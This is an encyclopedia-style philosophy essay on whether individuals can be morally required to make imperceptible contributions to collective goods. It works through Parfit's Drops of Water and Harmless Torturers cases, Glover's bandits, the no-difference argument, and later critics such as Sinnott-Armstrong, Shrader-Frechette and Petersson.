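# Imperceptible contributions to shared goods: can an individual be required to make them?

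## The cases and the question

Many shared goods, such as clean air or a fish stock that lasts, depend on a large number of small contributions. Some of these are *imperceptible contributions*, acts that add to a shared outcome but are so small, or have effects so widely spread, that they don't change anyone's condition in a way they could notice. Together such acts can relieve or cause great suffering, yet it seems that a person could leave any one of them undone without making anybody worse off. Since the 1970s, moral philosophers have argued about whether morality, or good sense, can still require an individual to contribute.

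The standard example is the Drops of Water, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in intense pain from thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart. The cart will be driven to the men, and the water shared equally among them. The cart is a *pool*, a common stock to which many people contribute and from which benefits are distributed. If everyone contributes, each man gets a pint. Each contributor adds a thousandth of a pint to each man's share.

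Parfit sets up the case so that the drop cannot matter in an unintended way. The water relieves the men's pain but does nothing for their health, because pain relief is the kind of benefit that most plausibly has to be felt to count. A man with nothing to drink might notice his first thousandth of a pint, so Parfit supposes that a hundred givers have already poured and asks about the other nine hundred. By then every man is sure of a tenth of a pint and, Parfit assumes, could not notice a thousandth more. Anyone who doubts this can add givers and thirsty men until the fraction is small enough. If one giver had kept his water, a thousand men would each have drunk a thousandth of a pint less and none would have gone without, so it would be wrong to say that each giver in effect supplies one man with one pint.

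The companion case concerns harm. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each, already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The switches still turn a million times in all and the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes the difference as one between concentrated and dispersed suffering, because the suffering each torturer causes used to fall on one victim and is now spread across a thousand. That description fits only if increments of pain too small to feel are real and add up, which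 some philosophers deny.

Both cases derive from one in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, partly in Glover's words. A hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes and eats one lunch. A week later the bandits are hungry again, but now they have qualms. They notice that each plate holds a hundred baked beans, and that the pleasure of eating one bean is too slight for anyone to detect. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate, and together they take all ten thousand. The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before, though no bandit has taken enough from any villager for that villager to miss it.

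Glover concluded that the harm each bandit does counts as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero. He called this the Principle of Divisibility, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper. Each bandit's fraction is a hundred beans, or one lunch, the same amount each bandit took on the first raid.

Much of the example's force comes from that first raid, an undisputed wrong with which the second can be compared. The water case has a similar counterpart, in which each giver carries his pint into the desert and hands it to one man. Parfit (1988), in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, called such pairs of cases "Glover Pairs" and held that the two cases in each pair are morally equivalent. On his view, if the total effects are the same, it makes no difference whether each person affects one other person or many people together affect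 many. The *sceptic*, who holds that a contribution that never makes a perceptible difference cannot be required, must deny this equivalence.

### Two forms of the question

The sceptic argues that an act guaranteed to leave nobody worse off is permissible, and that keeping back one pint leaves nobody worse off. This *no-difference argument* has a moral and a rational form, both of which appear in Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. In the moral form, a torturer can argue that he did nothing wrong, because his victim would have been in just as much pain without him. In the rational form, a giver can argue that he has no reason to pour in his pint, because it will change nothing for the men.

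The moral form of the question is whether it is wrong not to contribute, and the rational form is whether someone who already wants the shared outcome has reason to contribute to it. Either question can arise without the other. A man who cares nothing for the wounded may have no aim that pouring would serve, but he may still act wrongly if he keeps his water. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, introduces the torturers with an example that can illustrate the reverse case. A sign asks visitors to keep off a fine lawn, which would not survive if everyone ignored the sign, but one person's walk across it leaves no perceptible mark. If the visitors all love the lawn and owe nobody anything on its account, each can still ask what walking around it achieves.

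Among people who share the aim, the two forms coincide. Suppose all the givers want only that the men suffer less. Each then has reason to do whatever will reduce the men's suffering, and a duty to help them would require the same. If one pint does reduce their suffering, the giver has both the reason and, unless the sacrifice is too great, the duty. If it does not, both seem to lapse, and appealing to the givers' altruism would not help, because they are already acting on it. Parfit accepts that if single contributions really made no difference, "a rational altruist would not contribute", but he disputes that they make no difference.

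This sets the problem apart from the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, in which individual interests conflict. In Parfit's version, the police question two suspects separately, and each can confess or stay silent. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve. Whatever the other does, a suspect saves himself two years by confessing, so if both do what is better for themselves, each gets ten years instead of two. Both suspects have influence, since each confession adds ten years to the other man's sentence. The problem arises because the man who decides whether to confess is not the one who serves those added years.

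Parfit thinks that true two-person dilemmas are rare but that many-person versions are very common. Most of these involve *public goods*, outcomes that benefit even those who did nothing to produce them. Each contributor adds more to the total benefit than he gives up, but he gets back only a small share of what he adds. Enough concern for others would solve this problem, since an altruist counts the benefit to everyone. Altruism does not solve the problem in the Drops of Water, where the givers are already altruists. Nefsky points out that someone who keeps his pint in this case is not free-riding either, because he gets no benefit from what the others contribute.

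The problem can arise even for one person. Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) takes up Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man who raises his own pain by steps too small to notice. It argues that where effects are individually negligible, a single agent, or a collective with no internal conflict, can reach a ruinous outcome just by following its informed preferences. Practical cases often combine this difficulty with a conflict of interest. A driver who leaves his exhaust purifier broken saves himself the repair bill, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and also worsens each neighbour's air by an amount the neighbour could never detect. Removing the selfish motive would not remove the difficulty posed by imperceptible effects.

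### Three ways of making no difference

People say "it makes no difference whether I do it" about situations that have little in common. The driver's exhaust is a *dispersed effect*, one spread so thinly over many people that each receives an imperceptible part of it. The puzzle also requires these small effects to accumulate on the same people, because otherwise nothing terrible or very good comes of them. McMahan imagines a thousand people, the Inflictors, who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims whom no one else shocks. A million people then feel a faint annoyance and nobody is in agony. McMahan judges this wrong, but much less seriously wrong than what the Harmless Torturers do, even if the Torturers' shocks are also just perceptible and each Torturer inflicts the same total as each Inflictor.

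In a *threshold case* the outcome changes only when the number of contributions reaches a certain point. Parfit describes a hundred miners trapped in a shaft while floodwater rises. A lift can bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide enough weight. If three people are already on the platform, a fourth who steps on makes the difference between saving no one and saving all hundred miners.

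*Overdetermination* is a situation in which the outcome would have been the same if any one person had acted differently. If a fifth person joins the platform, any one of the five could step off and the miners would still be saved. If only two people are on it, the miners will drown even if one more joins or one leaves. A threshold case is therefore overdetermined whenever the number of people is far enough above or below the threshold, and a single person can change the outcome only when the number is close to it. Overdetermination can also arise with just two agents, as when two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed.

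Glover distinguished, as the Pomona College notes explain, *absolute* thresholds, where a sharp boundary separates one outcome from another, from *discrimination* thresholds, which are limits on what people can detect. The two are easy to confuse. An election has an absolute threshold because once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes don't change the outcome. Somebody who runs a heater during a power shortage crosses no absolute threshold, but may prolong the shortage for everyone by a hundredth of a second. Glover thought it was a mistake to excuse running the heater with reasoning that applies to the surplus vote.

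Parfit's variant of the water case shows where dispersed effects stop and overdetermination starts. The cart holds exactly a thousand pints, and a thousand givers have already filled it when you arrive with one more. A pint each will not fully relieve the men's thirst, but if you pour yours in, a pint will run over the side and down a drain, so you have no moral reason to pour. Each of the first thousand pints raised every man's share by a thousandth of a pint, but yours would raise nobody's. No man could feel a difference in either situation, though someone with a measuring jug could detect the increase from each earlier pint.

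Parfit sees a complication. If you pour anyway, the men would have drunk just as much without any one of the other givers, because your pint would have taken the place of his. All thousand and one contributions are then equally superfluous, and we cannot tell the useful ones from the useless one by looking back at what happened. Parfit answers by appealing to what people had reason to believe when they acted. The first thousand had good reason to think that their water would reach the men, while you could see that yours would not.

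How much the case of the full cart shows depends on whether one grants that a thousandth of a pint counts for something. Parfit notes in the 1988 draft that those who ignore imperceptible effects will classify the ordinary case as overdetermined too, because on their view no single pint makes the men better off, whether or not the cart has room for it. The sceptic can accept that each pint added in the ordinary case gives every man slightly more water, but denies that this makes any man's thirst less bad.

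### Marginal, average and expected effects

Much of the later argument depends on whether "what one person does" is measured by its marginal or its average effect. The *marginal effect* of a contribution is the difference it makes, given what everyone else does. The *average effect* is the total effect of all contributions divided by their number. While the cart has room, each pint added is another pint drunk, so a thousand givers deliver a thousand pints and both measures equal one pint. With 1,001 pints poured, the average is still just under one pint, but the marginal effect is zero. The gap is larger on the platform, where five people who together save a hundred miners save an average of twenty each, yet the marginal effect of any one of them is zero. If one of the five could go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone, he plainly should, although ten is less than his average effect of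 twenty on the platform. The two measures can also diverge gradually, when each further contribution does a little less good than the one before.

The *expected effect* of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of being the fourth person on the platform, and otherwise no chance of affecting anything, has an expected effect of ten lives saved. Expected effect is the natural measure for a threshold case in which nobody knows how many others will come. Its use is less obvious in the Drops of Water, where the giver is certain of the physical result. Parfit concedes that the two cases differ, because a very small chance is still a chance, whereas one can plausibly hold that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit.

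### Indiscriminability and transitivity

Two states are *indiscriminable* to a person who cannot tell them apart by comparing them directly. Most people, for example, cannot tell apart two neighbouring shades on a long paint chart. A relation is *transitive* if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A also bears it to C, as with "taller than". "Indiscriminable from" is not transitive, because each shade on the chart may look the same as the next although the first is white and the last is grey. Likewise, in Nefsky's description of the torturers' machine, any two adjacent settings on the dial feel alike to the victim, who feels no current at the first and is in excruciating pain at the thousandth.

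Most people would expect "at least as bad as" to be transitive when applied to pains. If one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. Suppose also that a pain cannot become less bad unless the sufferer could notice the change. No man could notice the effect of one more pint in the cart, so each man's thirst with 101 pints is at least as bad as with 100, his thirst with 102 is at least as bad as with 101, and so on up to a thousand. It follows that a man who has drunk a whole pint is in at least as much pain as he would have been after a tenth of one.

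## The argument that an unnoticeable contribution is never required

The sceptic does not have to accept that a whole pint does nothing for a thirsty man. That absurd result comes from stringing many comparisons together by transitivity. A sceptic who denies that "at least as bad as" is transitive for pains can agree that a man is far better off with a pint than with a tenth of one. The no-difference argument needs only one comparison at a time, between the outcome if a given person contributes and the outcome if he does not. For a giver who knows that a hundred others have already poured, it has three premises:

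1. However many more people pour, no man could tell the thirst he will have if this giver pours from the thirst he will have if the giver keeps his pint.
2. One state is worse for a man than another only if he could tell the two apart.
3. An act guaranteed to leave nobody worse off is permissible.

By 1 and 2, keeping the pint is guaranteed to leave no man worse off. By 3, the giver may keep it.

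Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, illustrates the argument with a machine that shocks one victim. A thousand people each decide independently whether to raise a hand, and the machine's power level equals the number of hands raised. By "guaranteed", Elga means that however many other people raise their hands, the victim is no worse off if you raise yours than if you don't. The argument therefore doesn't depend on predicting what others will do. Someone who says that his act will probably make no difference is making a different argument, which Elga sets aside. In the water case, the guarantee depends on the hundred pints already in the cart, so a giver who doesn't know whether anyone else has poured cannot use the argument.

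The sceptic takes the first premise from Parfit's description of the case. The second rests on the view that pain is something a person feels. If a man feels exactly the same with the drop as without it, the sceptic says, his pain is the same, even though he has drunk more water. This argument does not excuse harms that are only delayed. In *Pooled Beneficence* (2000), Cullity, who calls the sceptic an "imperceptibilist", excludes slow-acting poison from the argument because the victim will eventually be worse off in a way he can feel. Parfit likewise points out that a person may not notice a dose of radiation but will notice the cancer it causes.

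The sceptic can also accept that small benefits count. If the drop were just large enough for each man to notice, she could agree that a thousand such benefits outweigh the loss of one pint. But she claims that an unnoticeable drop does not benefit the man who receives it, so giving one to each of a thousand men benefits no one.

The sceptic can defend the third premise by asking who would have a complaint. If a giver keeps his pint, none of the thousand men can identify any way in which he feels worse. Parfit grants that in small communities, where a person can do great harm only by affecting someone significantly, it is plausible that we have harmed nobody if nobody has a ground for resentment. He thinks this test fails once one person's acts can affect millions. Elga's version of the premise applies only where nothing but well-being is at stake, so it does not cover a giver who owes his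 pint because he promised it.

Cullity adds that the people I am supposed to help should not care whether I contribute, since they will never feel the difference, but I do care, because I feel the loss. Requiring me to contribute would therefore demand a noticeable sacrifice for a gain that nobody would notice. I find this the sceptic's most persuasive argument, though it assumes that an unfelt gain is no gain at all.

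### A drive for pleasure and a large group

The best-known defence of a sceptical verdict in a real case is Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005), which surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and finds none of them defensible. His example is a Sunday drive in a petrol-hungry car, taken purely for fun. In the central passage, quoted in Barnett's *No Free Lunch*, Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that one drive warms the globe even infinitesimally, but argues that it would not matter if it did. Warming harms people only by changing the climate, and nobody can trace any storm, flood, drought or heat wave to a single drive. He concludes that the drive harms no one.

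An effect can be real even if nobody can trace it, so the argument also needs an account of causation. Course notes from the College of Charleston, also titled *It's Not My Fault*, summarise Sinnott-Armstrong's account. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, but such acts can still cause harm. If three people are enough to push an occupied car over a cliff and five are already pushing, a sixth who joins in causes harm too. In Sinnott-Armstrong's view, this is because the sixth person intends the harm and does something unusual. Unusualness is also why we call the struck match, rather than the oxygen, the cause of a fire. A Sunday driver does not intend to warm the planet and is doing something ordinary, so he is more like a person who pours a quart of water into a river already in flood.

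This defence does not rely on the premise that only noticeable changes count. In the Charleston notes' example of an imperceptible harm, someone fills a squirt gun by taking one drop from each of a thousand men dying of thirst. According to the notes, Sinnott-Armstrong claims that the drive does not do even this sort of harm. His defence is therefore little use to a giver in the Drops of Water, whose pint would certainly reach the men.

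In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend a limited form of the view, that there is no moral requirement to refrain from emitting "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas solely for enjoyment. They allow that refraining "may well be optimal or virtuous", in a passage reproduced in Improbable Research's *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018). They also hold that dangerous climate change is *emergent*, meaning that the large quantity of gas causes it as a whole and no single molecule causes part of it. Vance (2025) quotes their comparisons to a single molecule of oil, which does not cause part of the oil's sliminess, and to a plucked hair, which "makes no difference to a person's baldness".

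But plucking enough hairs does make a person bald. A blog post, *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), raises this point against Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong. They accept that large amounts of gas make a difference, and large amounts consist of small ones. If there is a smallest number of molecules that would have done the harm, then the molecule that brought the total up to that number made a difference. They could reply that there is no such number, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

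According to the Charleston notes, Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks individuals must press their governments to act on the climate. He thinks it is better to enjoy the Sunday drive while campaigning to make such drives illegal than to stay at home and do nothing further. The notes raise the worry that his reasoning would also excuse political inaction. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, makes the same observation about activism: one ordinary person's signature or attendance at a protest is unlikely to change a government's decision. Unless political acts differ in some relevant way, the argument that permits the drive also permits not campaigning.

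An older defence of not contributing appeals to self-interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group have no self-interested reason to help supply a good they will all share, unless someone compels them or rewards them separately. Each member bears the full burden of his own contribution, which has no noticeable effect on the supply, and he enjoys whatever the others provide whether or not he contributes. Parfit's fishermen, who share a lake, illustrate this. Each catches more over the next few seasons if he does not limit his catch, whatever the others do, though he lowers the total catch by much more than he gains. When they all fish without limit, they become unable to feed their families. Parfit regards this as a disaster that altruists would avoid, but he agrees that no fisherman acts irrationally in self-interested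 terms.

That is no defence for the givers in the desert, who are not trying to benefit themselves. But Olson extended his claim to unselfish people. He thought that a farmer who cut his production to raise prices for other farmers would be making a pointless sacrifice, because none of them would notice the benefit. Olson relies on the same idea as the no-difference argument, but his conclusion is stronger than that of Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, who allow that contributing may be the better choice.

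### Torturers and polluters

Cullity notes that people usually dismiss the sceptic by counterexample. The torturers are the most damaging one. Even in the Bad Old Days, the three premises permit each turn of the switch, taken singly, and Parfit infers that on this view none of those torturers ever acted wrongly. The sceptic can avoid this conclusion by judging the thousand turns together, as one man's treatment of one victim, because the victim certainly feels their combined effect.

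The same reasoning does not help with the Harmless Torturers, because each of them turns any given victim's switch only once. The argument therefore excuses all thousand torturers, even though together they cause a thousand people severe pain.

A sceptic can soften this by saying that the torturers act wrongly together although none of them does so individually. Cullity concedes that this is possible. A group may owe people it has treated unjustly a gesture of reconciliation that no member can make alone. If the group never makes it, the group has acted wrongly, but perhaps no member has. The sceptic can likewise agree that the givers ought collectively to fill the cart, and that anyone able to decide for all of them should have them pour. But she still has no objection to any particular torturer pressing his button.

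She can condemn the individual torturer without giving up a premise by appealing to his intention or his character. Parfit does not say what the torturers want, but it is natural to imagine that each presses the button because he wants his victims to suffer. We can think a man wicked for trying to hurt people even when his attempt adds nothing to their pain. This reply also explains the judgement that the Harmless Torturers are no better than they were in the Bad Old Days, since their aims have not changed. Sinnott-Armstrong's cliff case gives the reply some support, because the sixth person's intention in that case helps to make him a cause of the harm.

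This reply depends on the torturers' motives, however, and the same suffering could occur without them. Suppose a thousand drivers with broken exhaust purifiers live among a thousand other residents. One car's fumes make no resident's breathing noticeably worse, but the fumes from all the cars together leave every resident in as much pain as the torturers' victims. The drivers know this. They bear the residents no ill will and simply want to avoid the repair bill.

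If one driver's fumes all went to one resident, even Sinnott-Armstrong would say that the driver harmed that resident. Once the fumes spread out, the sceptic can no longer point to cruelty or a wish for anyone to suffer. She can't fault the drivers for carelessness either, because carelessness is a fault when it exposes others to harm, and on her premises no driver does that. Sinnott-Armstrong responds similarly to the charge that the Sunday drive expresses a vice, asking why driving for fun should be a vice if it harms no one.

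She could say that knowledge is enough, without intention. The Charleston notes suggest this in the cliff case, where someone who joins in pushing the car for exercise, knowing that there is a person inside, is still responsible for the death. But the drivers know what their fumes contribute to, as does a giver who keeps back his pint. If knowingly adding to a collective harm is wrong even when one's own addition makes nobody worse off, the third premise is false.

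The remaining option is to accept that no driver does anything wrong. Parfit acknowledges that many people would accept this, at least for ordinary pollution. Nefsky tests the verdict on an imaginary Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor swimming pool, flies away for frequent weekends and drives her large car to a shop just down the street. Nefsky finds it very implausible that the facts about climate change give Ms. Lavish no obligation to live differently. A determined sceptic will not share this intuition. But because polluters like Ms. Lavish act without malice, the sceptic cannot fault them on that ground, and has to accept that even Ms. Lavish has no such obligation.

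Someone who rejects her conclusion has several places to object:

- Neighbouring states may not all be alike to the people in them. Somewhere between a tenth of a pint and a whole one, a single drop may have to make a difference that a man could report.
- A change may not have to be noticeable to matter. A man's thirst could become slightly less bad without his being able to tell.
- The guarantee may fail outside the idealised cases. A contribution may have a tiny chance of triggering a large effect, unless *buffers*, such as an aid agency's reserves, absorb it.
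- An act that leaves nobody worse off may still be wrong, because of what a group does together or because it is unfair to leave the work to others.

Elga argues that the third premise is inconsistent with the claim that no step on the machine's scale makes the victim worse off, so at least one of them must be false.

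## Parfit's 1984 answer: judging an act by what the group does

Parfit rejects the sceptic's third premise, that an act guaranteed to leave nobody worse off is permissible. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, he argues that such an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts.

Parfit thinks that believing single contributions make no difference would undermine more than altruism. Some philosophers had held that people with this belief could still contribute because they dislike free-riding, or because they follow the Kantian test of doing only what they could rationally will everyone to do. Parfit doubts that either motive would still lead them to contribute. If my pint of water would do nothing for anyone, I am not profiting at others' expense by keeping it. I can also rationally will that people not contribute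 when they know their contributions would make no difference.

### The miners

Parfit rejects a tempting short answer to the sceptic, which he calls the Share-of-the-Total View. On this view, people who produce a benefit together each produce an equal share of it, so if a thousand givers relieve a thousand men, each giver does as much good as if he had relieved one man by himself.

The case of the trapped miners shows what is wrong with this view. If you are the fifth person on the platform, your share of the hundred lives saved is twenty, so on this view you should join the rescue even when you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. But the other four would have saved the hundred without you, so those ten people would die needlessly.

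We can repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever your joining takes from the shares of the others. Each of the four saves twenty-five people without you but only twenty if you join. Your joining reduces their shares by five each, or twenty in all, which cancels your own share of twenty. The revised view therefore implies that you should save the ten instead.

Parfit then changes the numbers. Only four people can reach the platform, and you could save fifty lives elsewhere. Your share of the rescue is twenty-five lives, so on the repaired view you should leave. But then the hundred miners drown, and fifty more people die in total than if you had stayed. A further repair would also credit you with what you add to the shares of the other three, who can save nobody without you. That adds seventy-five lives to your own twenty-five, for a total of a hundred. Each of the four is now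 credited with saving all the miners rather than a share of them, so the calculation compares what happens if you join with what happens if you don't.

Parfit states this comparison as a principle, C6: an act benefits people if its consequence is that they are benefited more, and harms them if its consequence is that they are harmed more. We would normally say that you benefited a man by saving him, even if someone else would certainly have saved him otherwise. Under C6 you did not benefit him, and if nobody else could save another person's arm, you should have used the time to do that.

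Parfit concedes a good deal to the sceptic in C6. Under C6, we measure what a person does by the marginal effect of his act, as the sceptic does when she compares the men's thirst with and without one more pint.

### The two gunmen

X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If X had held his fire, the man would have died anyway, and the same is true of Y. By C6, then, neither gunman harms him. Anyone who looks only at the effects of each particular act must conclude that neither does wrong, which Parfit finds absurd. He calls this restriction to single acts the Second Mistake, and he replaces it with principle C7, which has one clause for harm and one for benefit:

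- *Harm.* An act that harms nobody may still be wrong, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Each gunman acts wrongly because the two of them together kill the man.
- *Benefit.* An act that benefits nobody may still be morally required, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. In the desert, a giver may be required to pour even if his own pint relieves no one, because the pints together relieve everyone.

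The word "may" matters in both clauses. C7 allows the effects of a set to count, but it does not specify when they do.

It also does not specify who belongs to the set. The man would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore defines the group that together harms people as the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

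Parfit illustrates the definition with two poison cases. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both belong to the group. In the second, Y saves someone else in a way that unavoidably kills the man, and does so only because the man is already dying. Y would have left him alone if X had not poisoned him, so X is a "group" of one, and Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly.

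The definition does not always pick out a single group. With five people on the platform, the miners would have drowned if any two had stayed away, so ten different pairs fit the definition.

The case of the gunmen may not show much about the water cart. Each bullet would have killed the man if the other had missed, so a sceptic can condemn both gunmen without mentioning groups. But once a hundred pints are in the cart, another pint makes no noticeable difference, however many other people pour. The sceptic can therefore accept Parfit's verdict on the gunmen without extending it to the givers.

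### Two explanations of why a giver should pour

The third mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring very small chances. The fourth and fifth are ignoring very small effects and imperceptible effects when they fall on very large numbers of people. Parfit gives two explanations of why a giver should pour in his pint although no man will notice. The *single-act explanation* is that each pint makes every man's thirst slightly less bad, and these slight improvements add up to a large benefit across a thousand men. The *group explanation* is that the giver should pour because he and the others together greatly relieve the men, whether or not his own pint benefits anyone.

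In 1984, Parfit believed that the single-act explanation was true. He argued that people make small mistakes when they report other experiences, so they could also make them about how bad their pain is or how strongly they want it to stop. But he thought it better to rely on the group explanation, for several reasons.

Many people would reject Parfit's claim that a benefit can be too small to notice. To avoid the absurd conclusion that a whole pint relieves thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, they must deny that "at least as bad as" is transitive. They must then accept that nine hundred pints greatly reduce a man's pain although no single pint reduces it at all. Parfit infers that they must also consider the combined effect of the acts when they judge each one.

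The inference is convincing for a torturer who turns one victim's switch a thousand times, because he is responsible for every turn. It needs more support when the turns are divided among a thousand people. The sceptic agrees that the pints together relieve the men, but denies that this settles what any one giver must do.

Parfit also thought that other cases, such as the gunmen and coordination problems, already required an appeal to groups. Suppose two people produce the best result if both do B, the second-best if both do A, and a bad one if their choices differ. When both do A, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, although together they could have done better. Finally, Parfit knew of many people who saw nothing wrong in a lone torturer's adding one unnoticeable increment to pain that had natural causes. They could not consistently condemn each Harmless Torturer for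 an act with the same effect. Parfit still gave the group explanation in *Comments* (1986), but he withdrew it in the 1988 draft, where he went over these reasons again.

### The principles applied to the cart

C10 is the principle that tells a giver to pour. It has five conditions and a conclusion, and the nine hundred givers who have yet to pour appear to meet them all:

1. *The best outcome is the one in which people are benefited most.* Nothing is at stake in the desert except the relief of the men's thirst.
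2. *Each member of some group could act in a certain way.* Each of the nine hundred could pour in his pint.
3. *They would benefit people if enough of them did so.* A few hundred more pints would bring relief that every man could feel.
4. *They would benefit people most if they all did so.* If everyone pours, each man gets a full pint, the most the cart can give him.
5. *Each of them knows these facts and believes that enough of them will act.* A hundred givers have already poured, which Parfit counts as enough.
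6. *Then each of them ought to act in this way.* Each of the nine hundred ought to pour.

The group in C10 consists of people who could contribute, including those who don't. This matters because the principle must also apply to someone who keeps his pint and so adds nothing to any set of helpful acts. Under the fifth condition, C10 does not require a giver to contribute if he expects the others to stay at home, though another principle might. Parfit offers a parallel principle for harm, C12, under which each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly.

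The fourth condition is the weak point. If no benefit can be unnoticeable, then 999 pints relieve the men as much as a thousand do, so it is unclear whether the givers do the most good when all of them pour. Parfit considers the same objection in the case of the torturers and replies that the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he does not supply. Cullity reports that Michael Otsuka later used this difficulty against both C10 and C13.

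C13 deals with the latecomer who finds a thousand pints already in the cart. C10 might seem to tell him to pour, since he would be joining people who together help the men. C13 releases him in three steps:

- *There is a group whose members will together benefit other people.* The thousand givers are such a group.
- *A group is too large if one or more of its members could have held back without reducing the benefit.* With 1,001 givers, any one of them could have stayed at home and the cart would still be full.
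- *Someone who believes that the group is too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join.* The latecomer can see that the cart is full, so he has no reason to pour.

Because C13 refers to what people believe, the earlier givers still had a reason to pour, as none of them had grounds to expect the latecomer. C13 also gives the right answer in the mine case, where you know that a fifth person on the platform would be one too many.

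Parfit states C13 only for benefits, and it is hard to see how he could extend it to harms. Suppose two gunmen are about to shoot a man, and one shot is enough to kill him. If a surplus of killers removed the reason not to join in, a gunman who was sure that the other would fire could shoot without doing wrong, which contradicts C7. Parfit does not explain in this chapter why a surplus should cancel a reason to help but not a reason against harming.

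Cullity has a more general doubt about Parfit's method of deriving principles from plausible judgements about imagined cases. A sceptic who does not already agree that each giver ought to pour can reject C10 for implying it. Cullity thinks Parfit's central claim is correct, but that a defence of it has to offer the sceptic more than judgements she disputes.

### Shrader-Frechette on simplicity and risk

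In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we should not ignore acts with tiny effects on large numbers of people, but she disputes three arguments she finds in the chapter. The "Mistaken Pain Defense" is that pain can ease by an amount too small to notice, so there can be imperceptible harms and benefits. The "Total Effect Defense" appeals to the total effect of each action. The "Simplicity Defense" is that accepting imperceptible harms gives us a simple explanation of the torturers' wrongdoing, since they act wrongly because each inflicts a great total of suffering.

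She concentrates on simplicity because Parfit had already admitted misstating the argument about pain, and another critic, Bart Gruzalski, had challenged the appeal to total effects. She argues that Parfit's account looks simple only because his examples leave out what makes real cases hard. He assumes that we know which acts combined to cause the harm, treats every act as either harmful or harmless without mentioning risk, and uses pain to represent harm in general.

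In real cases, we seldom have that knowledge. We may know how likely a given exposure to vinyl chloride is to cause liver cancer without knowing whether it caused a particular patient's cancer. In a Michigan case over the drug DES, nobody could trace each victim's injury to a particular manufacturer, so the court divided liability by market share. Polluters can also exploit the uncertainty by claiming that the other acts needed to produce the harm never occurred or were unlikely to occur.

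Shrader-Frechette would instead count an increase in risk as a harm in its own right. Engineers of the time estimated that one rad of radiation caused about 0.0002 cancers, so they could assign a measurable effect to a single exposure. Likewise, a jolt that a torture victim can't feel might bring him closer to the point at which he will feel pain. Petersson reports that Gracely developed this probabilistic reading further in *Comment on Shrader-Frechette's "Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics"* (1989).

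Part of her criticism misses Parfit's argument. The explanation he calls simple is the single-act one, which needs no theory of collective responsibility. He admits that the group explanation is complicated but prefers it. She also claims that the appeal to groups depends on the transitivity of "at least as bad as", but Parfit offers it both to people who accept transitivity and to people who reject it.

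She and Parfit disagree less about imperceptible harm than she suggests. She denies that it exists, but by "imperceptible" she means impossible to measure, even with instruments. A thousandth of a pint is easy to measure, so by her standard it could benefit a man who felt no difference, as Parfit believes.

Her risk-based account suits radiation and industrial chemicals, whose victims eventually notice that they are ill. Parfit had set such cases aside as uncontroversial. In the Drops of Water he rules out any effect on health, so withholding a drop cannot make a later illness more likely. The giver also knows exactly how much water each man will receive. Her account would cover the torturers only if the victim would notice some jolt, and Parfit stipulates that the victim would notice none.

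Her point about evidence is harder to answer. C10 and C12 apply only to people who believe that enough others will act. A factory owner who has no good evidence about what other factories discharge may not believe this, even if all the discharges together make people ill. On her account, his own discharge counts against him whatever the others do, if someone can estimate the risk it adds.

### Petersson on what joining in amounts to

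What Parfit calls the Second Mistake is the belief that, when an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only that particular act's effects are relevant. Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston objected that this belief is a truism, since an act's effects just are the effects of that act. On Eggleston's reading, Parfit must mean that taking part can matter morally even when it changes nothing. In *Does Participation Matter?* (2009, first printed in 2003), Eggleston argues that this is inconsistent with Parfit's treatment of the miners, where joining the other rescuers does not matter morally.

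Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, replies that an act can be causally connected to a harm without making a marginal difference to it. Each gunman's shot starts a process that will kill the man unless something else kills him first. Petersson calls this a causal *tendency*, meaning something under way in the particular case, as when ice begins to give under a skater, rather than how often such acts turn out badly. The tendency is an effect of the individual shot, and it also places the shot in the set. Petersson argues that if belonging to the set makes the shot wrong, it does so because of this effect.

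He supports this with the collapse of the Newfoundland cod stock. Perhaps the cod would have disappeared just as fast without any one fisherman. If we still blame that fisherman, it can't be for belonging to a union or agreeing a plan with the others, since the fishermen may have had nothing in common except their connection to the collapse. We have no reason to say he took part in the collapse unless his own fishing at least tended to contribute to it.

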